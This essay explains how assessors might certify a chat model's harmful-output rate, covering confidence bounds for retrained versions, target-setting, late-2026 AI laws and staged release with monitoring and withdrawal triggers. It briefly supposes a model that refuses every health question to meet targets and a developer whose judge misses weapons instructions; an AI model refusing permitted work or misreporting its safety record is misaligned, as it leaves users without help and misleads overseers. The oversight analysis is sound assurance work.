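A new filter may still need testing, even though blocking replies should only remove harm. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, describe the general form of the argument that a safeguard can't make things worse. If an added safeguard can only prevent failures, the new system fails on a subset of the occasions when the old one failed, so its failure rate can't be higher. They still allow for some doubt, because added safeguards have occasionally made systems less safe. In a chat, a user whose answer is blocked may rephrase the question, which leads to a conversation that the old test never covered. A refusal can also do harm if the user needed urgent help.

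#### Credit for the old version's record

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a system much worse. Their method lets an assessor reuse the old record by stating how confident they are that the new version is no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar method to self-driving cars when the season changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions related work for cases with little data from after the change.

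Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old model's rate was at most one in 10 million, and 90% confident that the new model is no worse. The new model can exceed that rate only if at least one of these beliefs is false, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that it doesn't. By the conservative Bayesian formula given earlier, about 1.3 million clean conversations, instead of 3 million, would then be enough for 95% confidence in a rate below one in a million.

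The 90% figure is hard to justify. Salako and colleagues would base it on how often similar changes have made systems worse. In OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the newer model had a higher failure rate in five of the seven categories shown earlier. Those seven were selected from 20, and the models differed by more than a small repair, but the results give little support for assuming that a retrained model is no worse.

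Going back to a certified version is easier to defend. The old certificate applies again if the provider restores the old weights, prompt, filters and tools together and people still use the service in the same way.

### Choosing the target

An approving body could derive a target for a chat model as aviation regulators did, by deciding how much harm is tolerable and dividing it by the amount of use. Take a health-advice service with 1 million conversations a day, or 365 million a year. Suppose the body would tolerate ten serious injuries a year, and 1 harmful conversation in 100 leads to a serious injury because most users notice the mistake or don't act on the advice. The service could then have 1,000 harmful conversations a year, which gives a target rate of

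1,000 / 365,000,000 = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶.

All of these inputs are invented. The share of harmful conversations that lead to injury is the hardest to replace with a real figure. If that share were 1 in 10, the target would have to be ten times lower. Dividing the budget equally among ten categories of harm, as British regulators divided theirs among 100 failure conditions, would also lower the target for each category tenfold.

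The target also depends on the size of the service. The same budget gives a target of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ for a general service with 100 million conversations a day and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for a service with only 10,000, which allows 10,000 times as much risk per conversation. A company could loosen its target by splitting one service into ten, unless the body set a shared budget or a separate limit on the risk to each user.

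#### Comparing harm with benefit

Medical regulators would ask what happens to patients without the product. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, and it might also operate where a human couldn't.

Suppose that without the model, the health service's users would search the web, ask a friend or do nothing, and 1 in 1,000 would follow dangerous advice. If a harmful response is as dangerous as that advice, a model with a harmful-output rate of 10⁻³ is no worse than the alternative.

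The body could instead weigh injuries caused against injuries prevented. Suppose the model prevents 50 serious injuries per million conversations by persuading people to seek urgent care. If the body requires ten injuries prevented for each one caused, the model may cause at most five per million conversations. At one injury per 100 harmful conversations, that allows 500 harmful conversations per million, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

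| Basis for the target | Target rate | Clean conversations needed | Serious injuries caused per year at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten serious injuries a year | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 million | 10 |
| Ten injuries prevented for each one caused | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,000 | 1,825 |
| No worse than the alternative | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 3,650 |

The strictest target is 1/365 of the loosest, for the same service and assumptions about injuries. The fixed budget does not account for the 18,250 injuries that the service would prevent each year, while the other two methods allow more injured users as the service grows.

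Averages can also hide which users gain and which lose. If half of the users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist who gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 consultations, and the other half would have relied on alternatives that give it about once in 1,000, the average rate would be about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A model that matched this average would be 50 times as dangerous as the pharmacist for the first half. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a rule that a new computer must not increase risk is often ambiguous. In their example, an alarm's effect on safety depends on missed dangers, false alarms and how operators respond. A chat model that refuses every health question could meet any target for harmful responses without preventing any injuries.

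#### Who should choose

Statisticians can calculate how many test conversations each target rate requires, but they have no special authority to decide how many injuries are acceptable. Developers know their systems best but profit from a looser target, while users bear most of the harm. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini describe accepting a less stringent requirement, at least early in a system's life, as a socio-political decision about acceptable risk. That is a good reason to let a public body that answers to the people at risk choose the target. The body should publish its target before the test so that it can't choose one the model has already met.

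### What the law asks for in late 2026

Legislators in the European Union, Illinois and California have written rules about AI testing or audits, but none has set a maximum harmful-output rate for chat models.

Once the high-risk rules in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act apply, Article 9 will require providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their intended purpose. The article doesn't specify a threshold, confidence level or sample size. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, but a general chat model doesn't become high-risk merely because some people ask it about their health.

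The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 7 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York law.

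The Illinois Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements for the framework and related disclosures. A developer could therefore pass the audit without estimating a harmful-output rate. The Act also excludes risks from information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, an exclusion that resembles the medical comparison with an alternative.

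A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but its own framework determines what counts as substantial. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception if it acted reasonably and in good faith. A company could break this rule by advertising a very low rate of weapons instructions while hiding that its judge missed most of them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

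California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, creates a voluntary system for auditing AI. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator McNerney's office. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy an AI system. If someone sues over harm from a system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

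An auditor in either state could ask for an upper bound and check how the developer calculated it. The developer, the auditor or a later rule would still have to specify the target rate, the judge and the test distribution.

### Four views of what a bound is worth

People who accept all the calculations can still disagree about whether to use bounds in safety decisions.

#### Numbers make claims checkable

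An outside tester can repeat the test behind a certificate, whereas a claim like "our model is safe" is hard to refute. The National Research Council recommends explicit claims, preferably with numbers, because a system is dependable only in particular respects and under particular conditions. Littlewood and Strigini argue that experts who disagree about safety practices are disagreeing about which practices lead to fewer accidents, and that probability is the natural way to argue about that. They also count it as a benefit of using probability that a calculation can reveal when nobody has good grounds for confidence in a system.

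A developer who chooses both the judge and the test distribution can pick ones that make its model look good, and its bound then can't be compared with a competitor's. A regulator could solve this by setting a common test with hidden conversations. The results would help compare models, but they would bound the harmful-output rate in real use only if the test resembled that use.

#### Unsupported numbers should go

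Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, discusses standards that allow at most one dangerous failure in 100 million or a billion hours of operation. The best developers he knew of still left about one defect in every 25,000 lines of code, and testing couldn't show that the remaining defects were harmless enough. He found that no safety target, careful development process or mathematical verification could support claims of such low failure rates, and concluded that it was "Best simply to give them up".

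Ladkin's objection applies strongly to a developer who uses a test with no harmful outputs to make a claim about all future use, but not to a correctly calculated bound for a stated test distribution. Ladkin himself later published, with Littlewood, sample sizes for zero-failure tests.

Giving up a number also leaves the uncertainty in place. Littlewood and Strigini note that some respected engineers think assigning probabilities to design faults invites self-delusion, and want better development practices instead. But nobody can tell whether those practices are good enough without some estimate of how often systems approved under them fail.

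#### A bound is one part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Research Council calls its version a dependability case and expects it to combine testing with analysis, because testing alone is usually not enough. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly asks for evidence of excellent production and for independent checks that include statistical testing.

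A bound alone can miss harm that results from a wrong assumption in the specification, as the Council's account of a 1993 accident in Warsaw shows. An Airbus slid along a wet runway for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on. The software correctly followed its specification, which allowed reverse thrust only when both landing gears were compressed. The designers had wrongly assumed that an aircraft without compressed landing gear must be in the air. A chat model can likewise meet its written policy while a user comes to harm, because the policy assumed that the user would mention an illness.

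A safety case would list such assumptions next to the bound, along with evidence about the judge, the filters and the response to incidents. It can also include arguments that don't depend on the usage distribution. For example, if a model lacks a dangerous ability, it doesn't matter how often people ask for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks.

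Safety cases can fail too. Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers often combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly, and that two modest pieces of evidence don't justify very high confidence. Readers can also miss the weakest premise in a long document. The Council therefore suggests that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as writing it.

#### Only guarantees for all inputs are enough

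A low average rate offers limited protection if users can search for failures and share what works. A guarantee for every input would remove the need to know the usage distribution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for high-assurance guarantees that relies on a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The programme includes checks made while the system runs as well as proofs completed beforehand.

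A formal guarantee for all inputs would be stronger than any sampled bound if its specification and world model were right. Littlewood and Strigini object that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. The proof can also contain mistakes. For a chat model, the specification would have to define harmful advice for every user and subject, which human reviewers can't yet do consistently. Existing guarantees for language models cover only narrow sets of inputs or single replies, so requiring one for all inputs today would amount to banning general chat models. A ban could be defensible for a harm as serious as working weapons instructions, but it would be hard to justify for rude replies.

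The safety-case view handles the problems in the six premises best, because it makes officials examine the premises that sampling can't establish. It works only if officials are willing to refuse approval when one of those premises lacks evidence.

### A conditional sign-off

An official who can't establish the usage distribution before release can approve limited use and require evidence from that use before allowing more. Medical regulators do something similar when they approve a drug and keep monitoring it for rare side effects.

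Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a release that starts on a small scale can grow. They studied self-driving cars, but their method suits any system released this way. It gives the probability that the next period of use will pass without a mishap, which is more modest than claiming a very low failure rate.

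#### Calculating one stage

Suppose the health service wants to avoid giving advice that would probably kill someone who followed it. In the first stage, it handles 10,000 conversations a day for 30 days, and none of the 300,000 contains such advice. How large can the next stage be if the official wants 95% confidence that it will also contain none?

Let P be the assessor's confidence before the first stage that the model never gives this advice. If the assessor is wrong, the model gives it at some unknown rate, and x is the probability that the first stage would have been clean anyway. If the next stage is k times as large as the first, the probability that it is clean is

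[P + (1 − P) × x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P) × x].

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest probability. With P at 90% and k at 3, that value is about 0.62 and the probability is 95%. The next stage can therefore have 900,000 conversations, or 30,000 a day for 30 days.

The worst case is a model that gives deadly advice in about 1.6 conversations per million. It would pass the first stage 62% of the time but the second only 24%. A model with a much higher rate would probably fail the first stage, and one with a much lower rate would probably pass both.

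The result depends heavily on P. An assessor with 50% confidence at the start could allow only 60,000 more conversations, or six days at the first stage's volume. The clean first stage on its own gives an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, which is consistent with nine deadly answers in the next 900,000 conversations. Most of the 95% therefore comes from what the assessor believed beforehand, and a safety case would have to justify that belief.

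Bishop and colleagues think a real chance of zero failures is plausible only for very simple systems, and a chat model is not one. They suggest using confidence in a very low rate instead. If the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100 million, the probability of a second stage with no deadly answers falls only slightly, to about 94%. But a third stage, again three times as large as all earlier use, would have 3.6 million conversations. Even at a rate of 1 in 100 million, the chance of a deadly answer in that stage would be 3.6%, most of the permitted 5%. To keep growing at that pace, the developer would need stronger evidence from other sources.

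Failing to detect harmful answers also slows the release. If the monitoring catches only 80% of deadly answers, 300,000 conversations with no detected harm provide about as much evidence as 240,000 would with perfect detection, and the next stage shrinks to 720,000 conversations.

#### Conditions and withdrawal

The official could approve the second stage on the following conditions:

- The provider keeps the weights, system prompt, filters and tools fixed, or repeats the tests that a change requires.
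- Only adults in the countries covered by the first stage can use the service, and other companies can't build it into their own products.
- An automated judge screens every conversation for deadly advice, and reviewers check its flags and all user reports.
- Reviewers also read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations a week for less serious harm.
- The provider withdraws the model if either kind of monitoring reaches a stated trigger.

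For deadly advice, a single confirmed case should be the trigger. Bishop and colleagues state that one mishap completely undermines the confidence their method provides, so the argument for the current stage would no longer hold after one.

A trigger for less serious harm has to tolerate some failures. If the target is 1 in 10,000, a model exactly at the target will produce three harmful conversations in the weekly sample on average. A trigger of eight would then cause a false alarm in about 1% of weeks. It would almost certainly detect a tenfold increase within a week, but it would detect a doubling in only about a quarter of weeks. At a dollar per conversation, these reviews would cost $30,000 a week.

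The official could add a trigger based on how people use the service. The National Research Council gives the example of a protection system whose designers assumed it would have to act no more than ten times a year. If it has to act far more often, the Council advises taking it out of service or protecting it in another way until someone has reviewed the case. Here, the trigger might be that the share of conversations about overdoses exceeds the maximum assumed in the safety case. The official can also require some features regardless of usage, such as a clear route to emergency help, just as aviation regulators require evacuation equipment.

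#### Where staged release falls short

The calculation for each stage assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Bishop and colleagues consider this realistic for vehicles with fixed tasks in places such as mines, but not for consumer cars that manufacturers update often. Chat models also change often, and each wider release brings in new kinds of users. Monitoring can reveal a change in use, but those users may be harmed first. The National Research Council says that field trials in general rarely provide high confidence, even for less critical software.

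The first stage has the weakest support because no real use precedes it. With P at 90%, the method guarantees only a 90% chance that this stage will be clean. The official could reduce the danger by starting with informed volunteers and having a clinician check each answer before the user sees it. However, the checks would make those conversations less representative of later ones.

Staged release also requires a provider that can limit access to the model and withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither once other people have copied them, so the official would have to decide whether to approve unlimited use before seeing how the model behaves in any use.
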